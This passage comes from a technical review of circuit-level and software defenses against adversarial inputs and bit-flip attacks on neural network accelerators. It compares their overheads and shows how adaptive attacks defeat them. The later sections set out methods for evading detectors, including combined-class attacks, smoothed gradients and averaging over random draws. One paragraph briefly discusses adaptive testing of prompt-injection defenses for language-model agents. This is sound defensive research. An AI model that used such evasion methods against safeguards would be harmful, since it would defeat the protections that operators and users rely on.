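Unlike comparators attached to every MAC unit, the sensors don't grow with the accelerator, so their relative overhead is smaller on larger designs. In another experiment, Meyers used a small FPGA board with 53,200 lookup tables. Four sensors and their detection logic increased lookup-table use by 7.9% for one digit-reading network and by 21.6% for a smaller one. He used four sensors to speed up the experiments and says one is enough in practice, which would reduce the 21.6% to about 6%.

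The monitor on the large FPGA detects inputs unlike the training data, and the one on the small board detects hardware faults. Neither was designed to detect adversarial examples. The AUC for detecting unusual inputs to a digit-reading network was 1.00 for random noise, 0.93 for photographs and 0.86 for pictures of clothing, but only 0.69 for digits with distortions such as rotation or added lines. Adversarial images look even more like normal ones, but the attacker has chosen the changes for their effect on the network, so we can't predict from these results how well the sensors would detect them.

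Checking whether the network's largest output score is unusually low needs no sensor and sometimes works better than monitoring power. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, this check had an AUC of 0.82 for images of traffic signs, compared with 0.62 for the power monitor. The power monitor did better on a set of varied photographs, with 0.86 compared with 0.76.

The order of the images also matters because Meyers's accelerator doesn't reset its circuits between them, so the number of bits that flip depends partly on the previous image. He sets the threshold using pairs of normal images, and an abnormal image stands out when it follows a normal one. A normal image that follows an abnormal one might also stand out and cause a false alarm.

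A monitor that looks for faulty weights can combine evidence from many images, because a faulty weight remains faulty. In Meyers's example, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 36% false positive rate becomes usable if it raises an alarm only when at least 9 of 11 images look abnormal, which brings the false positive rate below 1%. A monitor that looks for manipulated inputs often can't combine evidence this way. A sticker on a road sign might stay in view for 11 frames, but a single manipulated photograph gives the detector only one image to judge.

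### Measuring power with a resistor

Paul and Zuzak designed their detector for someone who buys a device containing a neural network but cannot access the network's weights or intermediate values. They tested it on two STM32 microcontrollers, which are small general-purpose processors rather than accelerators. The detector adds a 10-ohm resistor to the power supply line and uses an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) to measure the voltage across it. Many microcontrollers, including these two, already have an ADC.

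Before the device goes into use, its owner runs about 100 normal inputs from each class and records the power trace of each one. A filter keeps only a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the processor's regular activity shows up. One filtered trace becomes the template for its class. The owner then correlates each of the class's other traces with the template to measure how much the traces of normal inputs vary.

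When a new input arrives, the detector correlates its trace with the template for the predicted class and gets a similarity *r*. It then uses a one-sample *t*-test, which Paul and Zuzak define as

$$t=\frac{\bar r-r}{s/\sqrt n}$$

in slightly changed notation. Here *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* normal similarities. The detector flags the input if the probability of such a large *t* is below 0.00001.

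With *n* = 100, this threshold corresponds to a *t* of about 4.7. The formula as written would flag any input whose similarity is more than 0.47 standard deviations from the mean, which includes about 64% of normal inputs. The results are far better than this, so the program probably divides by *s* alone, which puts the limit at about 4.7 standard deviations.

The tests covered networks that classify digits, small photographs and spoken keywords. Out of 318,400 inputs, the detector missed 40 adversarial ones and flagged no normal ones. Paul and Zuzak don't report how many of the inputs were normal, so it is hard to judge how significant the lack of false positives is. The result is also surprising, because a network sometimes misclassifies normal images, and the traces of those images should also differ from the template of the wrong class.

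The tests also included an attacker who weakens an adversarial change step by step until the detector no longer reacts. In 500 attempts per attack, every input that escaped detection had also stopped fooling the network. This attacker does not search for inputs that produce a normal-looking power trace, which would be a harder test of the detector.

### Delay and measuring equipment

The detector can run on the same microcontroller as the network or on a second one that receives the trace through a cable. The baseline inference takes 0.96 milliseconds, and analyzing a trace takes about 1.65. These are the total times if the device withholds its answer until the check is finished:

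| Where the analysis runs | Total time | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same microcontroller | 2.6 ms | 2.7x |
| Second microcontroller, SPI connection | 12.6 ms | 13x |
| Second microcontroller, I²C connection | 228 ms | 236x |
| Second microcontroller, UART connection | 871 ms | 904x |

Paul and Zuzak calculated the transfer times from the speed of each connection and measured the rest. Most of the delay in the last three rows comes from sending a 10-kilobyte trace. The device can avoid the wait by releasing its answer immediately and receiving any alarm later, but by then the application may have acted on a wrong answer. Even the fastest of the three connections takes 10 milliseconds per trace, so the detector could check only about one input in ten if the neural network ran continuously.

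The baseline of 0.96 milliseconds is probably for the smallest network. ResNet-20 needs about 41 million MACs per image, which would take around 0.8 seconds on a processor that runs at 26 MHz and completes at most two MACs per cycle. The 1.65 milliseconds of analysis would add only about 0.2% to that. Because the analysis is a fixed amount of extra work, larger networks would have a much lower relative overhead than the 2.7x in the table.

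The cheapest configuration, which uses the built-in ADCs, may also fall short of the reported near-perfect accuracy. The external ADC takes 105 million samples a second, but the built-in ones take just over 5 million. At that rate, samples can directly represent frequencies only up to about 2.6 MHz, a tenth of the 26.25 MHz that the filter selects. The signal can still appear in the samples as a false lower frequency, but the filter would have to be adjusted to find it. A trace of 5,000 samples from the built-in ADC also covers almost a millisecond, compared with 0.05 milliseconds from the external one. Paul and Zuzak don't report separate detection rates for the two types of ADC, so the 2.6-millisecond delay and the near-perfect accuracy may come from different equipment.

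The templates also take up memory. If each is as long as a trace, at 5,000 samples, and uses 2 bytes per sample, the templates for ten classes need 100 kilobytes. Those for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need 10 megabytes, far more than a small microcontroller has.

### Counting activity instead of measuring power

Counters give a cleaner signal than voltage because they record exact numbers of events. General-purpose processors already contain counters for events such as cache misses. *AdvHunter* (2024) detects adversarial inputs using only these counters and the network's predicted class. Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%. An earlier proposal, *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, similarly uses a graphics processor's performance indicators, and neither approach needs new circuits.

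A specialized accelerator may have no suitable counters, so the designer has to add them. *BARE-AI* adds counters to detect attacks on the stored weights. In these attacks, the input is normal, but the attacker flips bits in the memory that holds the weights, for example by repeatedly accessing neighboring memory cells. Flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million can reduce ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

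The added circuits record statistics of each layer's output, such as its average and its share of zeros. This is a much coarser summary than the paths of important neurons that *Ptolemy* compares. A small neural network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons reads the statistics and decides whether the weights have changed. *BARE-AI* reports these overheads for a 28-nanometre process:

| Network | Estimated accelerator area | Monitor area | Added area | Added time | Added energy |
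|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.27 mm² | 0.080 mm² | 3.5% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.39 mm² | 0.131 mm² | 3.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.52 mm² | 0.155 mm² | 3.4% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| VGG-16 | 6.78 mm² | 0.260 mm² | 3.8% | 9.3% | 2.5% |

The monitor's area comes from a circuit design, but the accelerator's area is an estimate scaled from Eyeriss, a 65-nanometre research chip. Multiplying Eyeriss's 12.25 mm² by (28/65)² gives 2.27 mm² for AlexNet. The estimate assumes a larger accelerator for each larger network, although in practice one chip often runs networks of different sizes. If the 2.27 mm² chip ran VGG-16 with the largest monitor, the monitor would add 11.5% to the chip's area instead of 3.8%.

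Using fewer counters reduces the time overhead. With about 20 counters, the monitor detects 93.6% of attacks and adds 6.3% to the running time. Adding more counters hardly improves detection. The overhead doesn't depend on the number of flipped bits, whereas error-correcting codes need more extra memory for each additional flipped bit they must correct.

However, the detection rates and the hardware figures are for different detectors. The rates of up to 98% come from a combination of three larger classifiers, which the researchers ran on a graphics processor with software in place of the counters. The hardware figures are for the 16-8-4 network, which is meant to imitate that combination. *BARE-AI* doesn't report how much accuracy the imitation loses.

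These results are also weak evidence about detecting adversarial inputs, because a flipped weight affects every image, while an adversarial change affects only one. Counters can even miss attacks on the hardware itself. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which shares two authors with *BARE-AI*, tested a detector with similar counters against a malicious module hidden in the software or hardware that runs a network. Given 150 traces with the module active and 150 without, the detector did no better than guessing. If an attack leaves the recorded statistics almost unchanged, a better classifier can't recover the missing information.

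### Calibration, drift and other workloads

Power monitoring does not change the accelerator's arithmetic, but the detector must be calibrated for each device. Two chips of the same design draw slightly different amounts of power, so Paul and Zuzak's method needs new templates for every device and every change to the network. *BARE-AI* also sets its thresholds separately for each device and network. Recording templates from 1,000 inputs takes about a second, at 0.96 milliseconds per inference. Repeating the process as the chip ages is harder, because the owner needs inputs known to be normal.

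Other activity on the chip adds noise to the power trace, because all circuits that share a power supply affect its voltage. A video decoder or a second neural network can change the trace while the monitored network processes a normal image. Temperature also affects the trace. A microcontroller that runs one small network avoids much of this noise, but a large FPGA may run several unrelated circuits at once. Activity counters are less affected because they record only the accelerator's own values, but they have to be connected to its datapath.

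An alarm from a power monitor also doesn't identify its cause. Paul and Zuzak note that a failing component or a software update can produce the same deviation as an adversarial input. The application can reject the input in every case, but if the cause is drift, it will keep rejecting normal inputs until someone recalibrates the detector.

The sensor can also become a security risk. Meyers used the same kind of on-chip voltage measurements to reconstruct the private images and sounds that an accelerator was processing. A designer who adds a sensor therefore has to keep its raw readings from other users of the chip. *BARE-AI* keeps its counter readings inside the monitor and outputs only the verdict and, optionally, the number of the affected layer.

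## How much cheaper is a defense in hardware than in software?

Most of the defenses described so far can also run on an ordinary CPU or GPU. Designers often justify new circuits by pointing out that the software versions take ten or more times as long to run as the undefended network. Some of the hardware's speed advantage comes from the circuits, but much of it comes from comparison with inefficient software, or from changes to the method that a programmer could also make.

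### The same defense in both forms

These are total running times, each relative to the same network without the defense on the same platform:

| Defense | Software | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| *DNNShield*, GPU | 15x to 25x | 1.53x (ResNet50), 2x (VGG16) |
| *DNNShield*, CPU | 2.43x to 4.47x | same |
| *HASI*, GPU | 14x to 20x | 1.6x (ResNet50), 1.99x (VGG16) |
| *HASI*, CPU | 2.25x and 3x | same |
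| *Ptolemy*, basic method, AlexNet | 15.4x | 12.3x |
| *Ptolemy*, basic method, ResNets | 50.7x (ResNet50) | 195.4x (ResNet18) |

Samavatian and colleagues tested *DNNShield* and its earlier version, *HASI*, on the same Intel Core i7 CPU and Nvidia RTX 2060, a GPU from 2019, but the software figures differ. The highest CPU figure is 3x in one paper and 4.47x in the other, so the details of the program clearly matter. The GPU range for *HASI* is also uncertain, because the paper gives 14x to 20x in the abstract and 6x to 20x in the results.

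On the GPU, *DNNShield* spends most of its extra time generating random numbers. The program calls a random number function for every filter from which it drops weights, and Samavatian and colleagues note that this function doesn't appear to be optimized for the GPU. A GPU can do thousands of operations at once, but each separate call adds a fixed delay. ResNet50 has about 26,500 filters, so if each call took 10 microseconds, the calls alone would take about a quarter of a second per noisy pass. Drawing all the numbers in one call would avoid most of this delay.

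*Ptolemy*'s basic method is slow in software because it has to store and sort the products, two problems that Gan and colleagues also had to work around in hardware. AlexNet's 724 million products would fill about 1.4 gigabytes per image at 2 bytes each, and sorting leaves most of a parallel processor's units idle.

### How much of the gap comes from the circuits

Samavatian and colleagues' figures most plausibly imply that *DNNShield* would take about 2.2x on ResNet50 and 2.35x on VGG16 on an accelerator without the sparsification circuits. The least favorable reading gives at most 2.9x.

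An accelerator without the new circuits would therefore already be far below the GPU's 15x to 25x. A GPU program that generated random numbers efficiently would run the same number of passes, so it should also fall to between 2x and 3x. Samavatian and colleagues don't test such a program. If the estimate is right, the circuits save up to about a third of the running time, and the tenfold difference in the table is mostly due to a slow library function.

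The circuits help the basic version of *Ptolemy* even less. On AlexNet they lower the ratio only from 15.4x to 12.3x, and even this gain is uncertain because the two figures may assume different values of θ. The 12.3x applies when the important neurons must account for half of each output (θ = 0.5), but *Ptolemy* reports the software figure while discussing θ = 0.9, where the hardware ratio is 25.7x. The ResNet figures don't resolve this because they come from two different networks.

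*Ptolemy* gets down to 1.02x on AlexNet by switching to absolute thresholds and forward extraction. Forward extraction picks neurons by their output values, which a GPU program can also read. Gan and colleagues don't report how long this variant takes in software. Backward extraction with absolute thresholds makes a better case for new circuits, because it has to inspect every product. A comparator beside each MAC unit can do that as the product appears, while a program would have to interrupt a highly optimized multiplication routine.

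### Ratios with different baselines

A lower ratio doesn't always mean a faster system. Let *B*<sub>s</sub> and *B*<sub>h</sub> be the running times of the undefended network in software and on the accelerator, and let *r*<sub>s</sub> and *r*<sub>h</sub> be the ratios from the table. The accelerator's real advantage is then

$$\frac{T_{\text{software}}}{T_{\text{hardware}}}=\frac{r_s\,B_s}{r_h\,B_h}.$$

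Suppose a GPU runs a network in 5 milliseconds per image and a small FPGA takes 50. If a defense multiplies the runtime by 20 on the GPU and by 2 on the FPGA, both take 100 milliseconds. The FPGA may still use much less energy.

The CPU figures for *DNNShield* show the same effect. They look much better than the GPU figures, but Samavatian and colleagues explain that the network itself runs very slowly on the CPU. Generating random numbers therefore takes a small share of the total time.

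### Feature squeezing and its four passes

A fairer test compares a hardware defense with the best software alternative, for which Samavatian and colleagues chose feature squeezing. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) is based on the observation that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which leaves attackers room to hide their changes. A squeezer removes some of that detail, and the detector checks whether the network's output changes.

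One squeezer reduces the number of possible colors. Another smooths the image locally, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also lists non-local smoothing, which combines similar patches from different parts of the image. The detector needs several squeezers because they remove different kinds of change. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that reducing the colors removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few.

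If *p(x)* is the network's list of probabilities for image *x*, and *s<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the image after squeezer *i*, the detector calculates

$$\max_i \lVert p(x)-p(s_i(x))\rVert_1$$

and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. For normal images the predictions should be very similar, according to *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), while for adversarial ones they differ substantially. With three squeezers, the network has to process three squeezed copies and the original. That makes four passes, plus the time for the squeezers themselves.

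*DNNShield*'s slowdown of 1.53x to 2x makes it between 2 and 2.6 times as fast as feature squeezing at 4x. On a GPU with idle units, though, feature squeezing may take much less than four times as long as unprotected inference, because all four versions of the image are available almost at once and can be processed as a batch, while *DNNShield*'s passes have to run one after the other. Batching doesn't reduce the number of operations, so feature squeezing still uses roughly four times the energy, and on a small accelerator whose MAC array is already busy it also takes about four times as long. It is also known to fail against attackers who design their images to survive the squeezing.

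More recent software detectors have a wide range of overheads. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports one whose own steps add 0.134 milliseconds to the 0.47 that VGG16 takes to classify a small image on a CPU, or about 28.5%. That figure holds only if the detector's helper models run at the same time as the classifier. A device with one busy processor would have to run them in turn, and each would add about as much time as the classifier takes.

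*AdROD* (2026) protects networks that detect cars and pedestrians in camera images. Its most thorough version runs ten networks on every frame, which adds about 13 times the normal inference time. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded GPU board, it runs at 5.4 frames per second, too slow for a 30-frame-per-second camera. A second version can run only an anomaly check, which adds about 3%.

Defenses against printed patches can be even slower. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) measured 0.97 seconds per image for spatial smoothing and 7.98 seconds for DIFFender, a more accurate defense. The paper's own detector uses a large vision-language model and takes about 2 seconds. New circuits for the classifier would hardly reduce these times, because most of the computation happens outside it.

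### Randomized smoothing and the price of a certificate

Every defense so far offers only test results against particular attacks. Randomized smoothing provides a certificate, which is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The classifier runs on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and the most frequent class becomes the answer. If that class has probability *p<sub>A</sub>* > 0.5 under noise of strength σ, a simplified form of Cohen and colleagues' formula guarantees the same answer for every change with a Euclidean length below

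$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Nobody can calculate *p<sub>A</sub>* exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by counting. To keep the proof valid, it uses a cautious lower bound instead of the observed share. Suppose that all *n* noisy copies get the same class. With an accepted error probability of 0.001, the lower bound is 0.001<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With σ = 0.5, this gives the largest radius that each number of passes can prove:

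| Noisy passes | Lower bound on *p<sub>A</sub>* | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Running a thousand times as many passes increases the radius by a factor of only about 2.5. A designer who needs a small radius can therefore run far fewer passes, at least for images with a *p<sub>A</sub>* close to 1. Proving any radius takes many passes when *p<sub>A</sub>* is close to 0.5.

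These radii are small for large images. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so changing every value by 8/255, a common limit in attack tests on small images, produces a total change with a Euclidean length of about 12. The certificate covers only much smaller changes or changes to a small part of the image.

The original work by Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 passes per ImageNet image, which took about 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a more typical recent budget of 100 passes to choose the class and 10,000 to estimate its probability. Newer hardware hasn't made the full procedure practical. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed 100,000 passes on a data-center GPU (the A100) and two small edge devices, and compared them with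 their own faster method:

| Device | Network and images | Standard method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s |
| A100 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 123.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 33.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet, CIFAR-10 | 240.2 s | 0.9 s |

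The faster method assumes that the network responds almost linearly to small noise. It calculates how the noise would spread through the network, then samples from a simple distribution of the output probabilities. Its guarantee therefore depends on how accurate this approximation is. The method also still takes considerable time. In the 10.8 seconds it needs, the A100 could run nearly 9,000 of the standard method's passes.

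Another way to save time is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from a procedure with 2,000 passes, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to produce the certificate, and replaces the 1,950 with a single pass. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the resulting 51-pass check approves 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full procedure. If the detector runs the full procedure whenever the short check rejects an image, it approves 72% and needs 829 passes on average. At 1.2 milliseconds per pass, roughly the A100's speed in the table, the full procedure would take about 2.4 seconds, the short check 60 milliseconds and the combination 1 second on average. The weaker guarantee limits how often the check wrongly approves an altered prediction on average (5% of inputs in this test), but it proves nothing about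 an individual image.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict in one pass the result of 10,000 noisy passes. It certifies nearly as many correct answers, within 0.84 percentage points. Preparing the training data takes so many passes that the method saves computation only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, but a camera at 30 frames a second delivers 100,000 in less than an hour. Programs that stop sampling early are a stronger comparison because they averaged only 5,883 or 7,281 passes on CIFAR-10. The second network saves computation over them only after about 200,000 images.

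Park and colleagues' main tests allow each certificate a 25% chance of being wrong, which is far too high for a safety-critical device. The calibration also assumes that future images resemble the ones used to set it up, but an attacker's images may not resemble them.

The circuits from earlier sections can only partly make up for the number of passes. If skipping weights made every pass three times as fast, 10,000 passes would still take more than 3,000 times as long as one pass at the original speed. An accelerator also can't reuse the early layers' results between passes, because the noise is added to the image. Ganesan and colleagues' Gaussian generator would need 0.75 milliseconds to generate the noise for each ImageNet copy, or 75 seconds for 100,000 copies.

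Randomized smoothing usually also requires retraining. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the standard method certified hardly any images when the network had been trained without noise. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 8.4%, compared with 63.4% after training with noise. A designer who can retrain the network could also use adversarial training.

### Adversarial training on an unchanged accelerator

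Adversarial training moves the work to the period before the chip goes into use. If the attack used in training takes *K* steps, each training image needs about *K* additional forward and backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as long as two forward ones, so the extra work is about

$$3\,K\times\text{training images}\times\text{repetitions}$$

forward passes. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, 200 repetitions and ten attack steps, that is 300 million forward passes. Training as a whole takes about 11 times as long as usual.

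A defense that adds half a pass to every input would use as much computation as the training after 600 million inputs. One camera at 30 frames a second would take about 230 days to process that many, but a thousand cameras would take less than six hours. For a product that sells in large numbers, the training therefore takes little computation compared with even a light runtime defense. The loss of accuracy on normal images matters more. It is roughly 8 points or more for the CIFAR-10 networks in the previous sections.

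Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FPGA Adaptive Neural Network Quantization for Adversarial Image Attack Defense*, tested this approach on an actual FPGA. Their network recognizes German traffic signs, with 4-bit weights and 2-bit intermediate values, and all its weights fit in the FPGA's on-chip memory. To add the defense, they replaced the weights with adversarially trained ones and generated a new configuration file. The accelerator performs the same operations as before and needs no more storage.

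Accuracy on normal images rose from 90.0% to 92.5%. With the original weights, the network classified 66% of images correctly under white-box attacks and 84% under black-box ones. The new weights raised these figures to 81% and 88%. The improvement on normal images is unusual and depends on the attack used in training. In Lu and colleagues' tests on a PC, training with the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method raised normal accuracy by 1.1 points, but training with a multi-step attack lowered it by 3.1. The FPGA tests used only 2,100 images and three fairly simple attacks, so they are better evidence about the hardware overhead than about robustness.

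Lu and colleagues also moved a form of feature squeezing onto the accelerator. It reads only four bits of each color value. Because it runs the network once, it adds no passes but can't detect an attack by comparing answers. It helped against white-box attacks but reduced accuracy on normal images and under black-box attacks. In the PC tests, accuracy on normal images fell by 3.7 points with four bits and 13.2 with three. On this network, adversarial training was clearly the better of the two changes that add no overhead.

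The accelerator used all 360 of the FPGA's multiplier blocks but only 45% of its lookup tables. A detector that needs multipliers would have to share them with the classifier or require a larger device, while new weights fit without any changes. The board drew about 2.8 watts and was roughly 11 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia RTX 4000 GPU. The advantage comes from the accelerator, so the retrained network keeps it. The comparison probably overstates the advantage because the GPU achieved only about 70 billion operations a second, around 1% of what such a card can do.

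### When new circuits are worth having

If the developer can retrain the network and the accuracy loss is acceptable, adversarial training on an unchanged chip has the lowest overhead. Samavatian and colleagues object that this training covers only certain kinds of changes to the input and doesn't scale to large datasets like ImageNet. The second objection is out of date, since Liu, Hou and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that classified 65.4% of normal ImageNet images correctly. The first still holds, and *AdROD* also found that adversarial training added no delay but failed against threats that weren't part of the training.

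A detector makes more sense when the owner has no training data, when an authority has already certified the weights, or when the application must know when it is under attack. Even then, the designer should first try the detector on the existing chip. *DNNShield* would take roughly 2.2x to 2.35x the normal runtime on an accelerator without its special circuits. If the device can tolerate that delay, there is little reason to design a new ASIC to reach 1.53x or 2x. The circuits are easier to justify on an FPGA, because they use only about 1% more of each type of resource and the owner can load them onto a chip already in use.

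New silicon is easier to justify when the detector needs information that software can't get without high overhead, such as every product inside the MAC array, and when there is no time for a second pass. *Ptolemy*'s absolute-threshold variants meet both conditions on AlexNet, but on ResNet18 they take 2.1 to 3.2 times as long as inference alone, which is about the same as adding one or two passes.

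A designer who can accept 1.5 to 2 times the baseline running time could instead run a larger adversarially trained network, which might recover some of the lost accuracy without new circuits. Samavatian and colleagues compare their detector with feature squeezing and other runtime defenses, but not with this alternative.

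## Does the protection hold against an attacker who knows the defense?

Most of the detection rates in the previous sections were measured against attackers who knew the classifier but not the circuit protecting it. A real attacker can read the published design, or buy the chip and experiment with it. If that is enough to get past the defense, the added area, power and running time provide very little protection.

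The methods for testing this come largely from three papers on software defenses: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Together they describe attacks that fully or partly defeated 30 published defenses. None of the 30 was a hardware design, but several work on the same principles as the circuits described so far.

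### Attacks built for one detector

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an image that fools the classifier and the detector at once. Carlini and Wagner turn this into an ordinary attack by treating "adversarial" as one more class. If *Z<sub>j</sub>(x)* are the classifier's raw output scores for its *N* classes and *d(x)* is the detector's score, positive for images it would flag, the extra class gets the score

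$$Z_{N+1}(x)=\big(1+d(x)\big)\max_{j\le N} Z_j(x).$$

Suppose the highest score among the original classes is 10. With *d* = 0.2, the extra class has the top score, 12, so the detector flags the image. With *d* = −0.3, the extra class scores only 7 and the image passes. The attacker runs a standard attack on this combined network, aiming for any wrong class except the extra one.

Separate detector networks did worst in these tests. One caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker did not know about it, but the combined attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another detector read the values of an inner layer, as the one by Sterneck and colleagues does. It caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a false positive rate of 28%, and the combined attack defeated it completely. These results give reason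 to doubt every accelerator that relies on a second network for protection.

Carlini and Wagner also found that success on handwritten digits often doesn't carry over to other datasets. One detector worked on digits only because attacks had altered the border pixels, which are nearly always black in normal images. Another measured how typical an image's late-layer values were for the predicted class. It nearly doubled how much an attacker had to change a digit image, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial images looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time. *DeepFense* similarly measures the distance from a class center, and its results against adaptive attacks are for digits.

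### Hidden gradients

An attacker usually finds a perturbation by following the gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes raise the network's error fastest. Some defenses make this direction misleading or impossible to compute, but the adversarial images still exist. This is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of rounding an undefended network's output scores to extremely fine steps. The network is as easy to fool as before, but a gradient attack fails because the rounded scores have a slope of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still find the direction by comparing the scores of slightly different images.

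Athalye and colleagues get around steps like these by running the network normally on the forward pass and substituting a smooth function when they compute the gradient. One defense they tested converts each pixel into a row of bits, each set to 1 if the pixel exceeds that bit's threshold. The designers' own attack left the network with 50% accuracy. Replacing each step with a ramp in the gradient calculation reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image.

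The same technique might work against *Ptolemy*, whose activation paths also consist of bits. Gan and colleagues' adaptive attack imitated all the values underlying those bits. An attacker who used ramps around the thresholds could target the bits directly.

A random defense needs a different remedy, because its gradient changes on every run. The attacker averages over *n* random draws *r<sub>i</sub>*:

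$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

This technique is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The random part of an average over *n* draws shrinks with the square root of *n*, so 100 draws leave a tenth of it. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step to reduce the accuracy of a defense that randomly drops intermediate values to 0%. Averaging also lowered the accuracy of a defense that randomly resizes and pads each image from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten. The designers of that defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible and wrote that it "may not even converge".

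"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defenses and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. Adversarial training did not rely on them and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the paper's attacks.

Making an attack slow to compute gives no lasting protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense does not become more robust when each attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This matters for the approximate multipliers of Guesmi and colleagues, whose white-box test was limited by a simulation that took days per image. An attacker who owns the chip can skip the simulation and use the chip's outputs.

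### Adaptive tests that are too weak

By 2020 nearly every new defense came with a test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses they examined. Often the designers' own attack had optimized the wrong quantity or stopped too early. In one case, tripling the step size cut the defended model's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one of a different type cut it to 0%.

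Four of the software defenses in these papers resemble circuits from earlier sections:

| Software defense | Similar circuit | Result before the new attack | Result after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares output scores with and without noise in the image | *DNNShield* | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Repeats the run with randomly chosen values switched off | *DNNShield* | 95% detected | 98% of attacks succeed |
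| Lets three networks with different bit widths vote | *2-in-1 Accelerator* | 13.5% accuracy, changes up to 0.1 per pixel | 1.5%, changes up to 0.031 |
| Keeps the largest 10% of each layer's values and sets the rest to zero | *SINAI* | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |

The resemblance is only partial. *SINAI*, for instance, replaces the smaller values with estimates instead of zeros, so its outputs should vary less abruptly as the image changes.

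The network in the last row had also been through adversarial training, and the added defense left it far less robust than training alone would have. The same happened with the defense that converts pixels to bits, which reached 30% accuracy with adversarial training, compared with about 50% for the training alone. A network trained against an attack that the defense confuses never learns to resist a better one. Both *2-in-1 Accelerator* and *SINAI* build on adversarial training, so either could fall below the accuracy of the network without noise.

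Recent guidance on language models also calls for adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 defenses against malicious instructions and describes testing in that field as worse than it was for adversarial images a decade earlier. It recommends that tests also include human attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that fixed attacks don't show how a resourceful attacker would adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defense's inputs and decision rules but not its weights, and has up to ten rounds of queries. An attacker who has read a chip's published design but can't extract the weights is in a similar position.

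### Warning signs in the hardware results

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than those with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time.
- Random search finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing a larger change doesn't raise the success rate.

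Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defense. A defense without any of the five signs can still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticize treating the signs as a sufficient test, especially for defenses that inject noise.

*DNNShield* shows several of the signs. Samavatian and colleagues attribute the failure of their averaging attack to the way the noise changes with the model's confidence on each image. That is plausible, since a search is harder when its objective keeps changing. But averaging completely defeated the random resizing defense, whose designers had also doubted that a stronger attack would converge.

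Samavatian and colleagues' other adaptive attack imitates a normal image. It follows a suggestion by Tramèr and colleagues, but with changes that probably weaken it. The original version matches raw output scores and averages the match over the noise. Samavatian and colleagues match probabilities instead, and they describe averaging only as a separate attack. Carlini and Wagner advise against probabilities because their values vary by several orders of magnitude, which makes the terms of the attack very hard to balance.

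At the strongest setting, this attack often failed to fool even the unprotected network, although it had no fixed limit on how much it could change the image. Samavatian and colleagues explain that keeping the change small conflicts with imitating the normal image. That accounts for the large distortions but not the failures, since a well-tuned attack without a limit should succeed every time. A better test would search for images that the network classifies with moderate confidence, because the detector applies less noise to them, and average their raw scores over many noisy passes.

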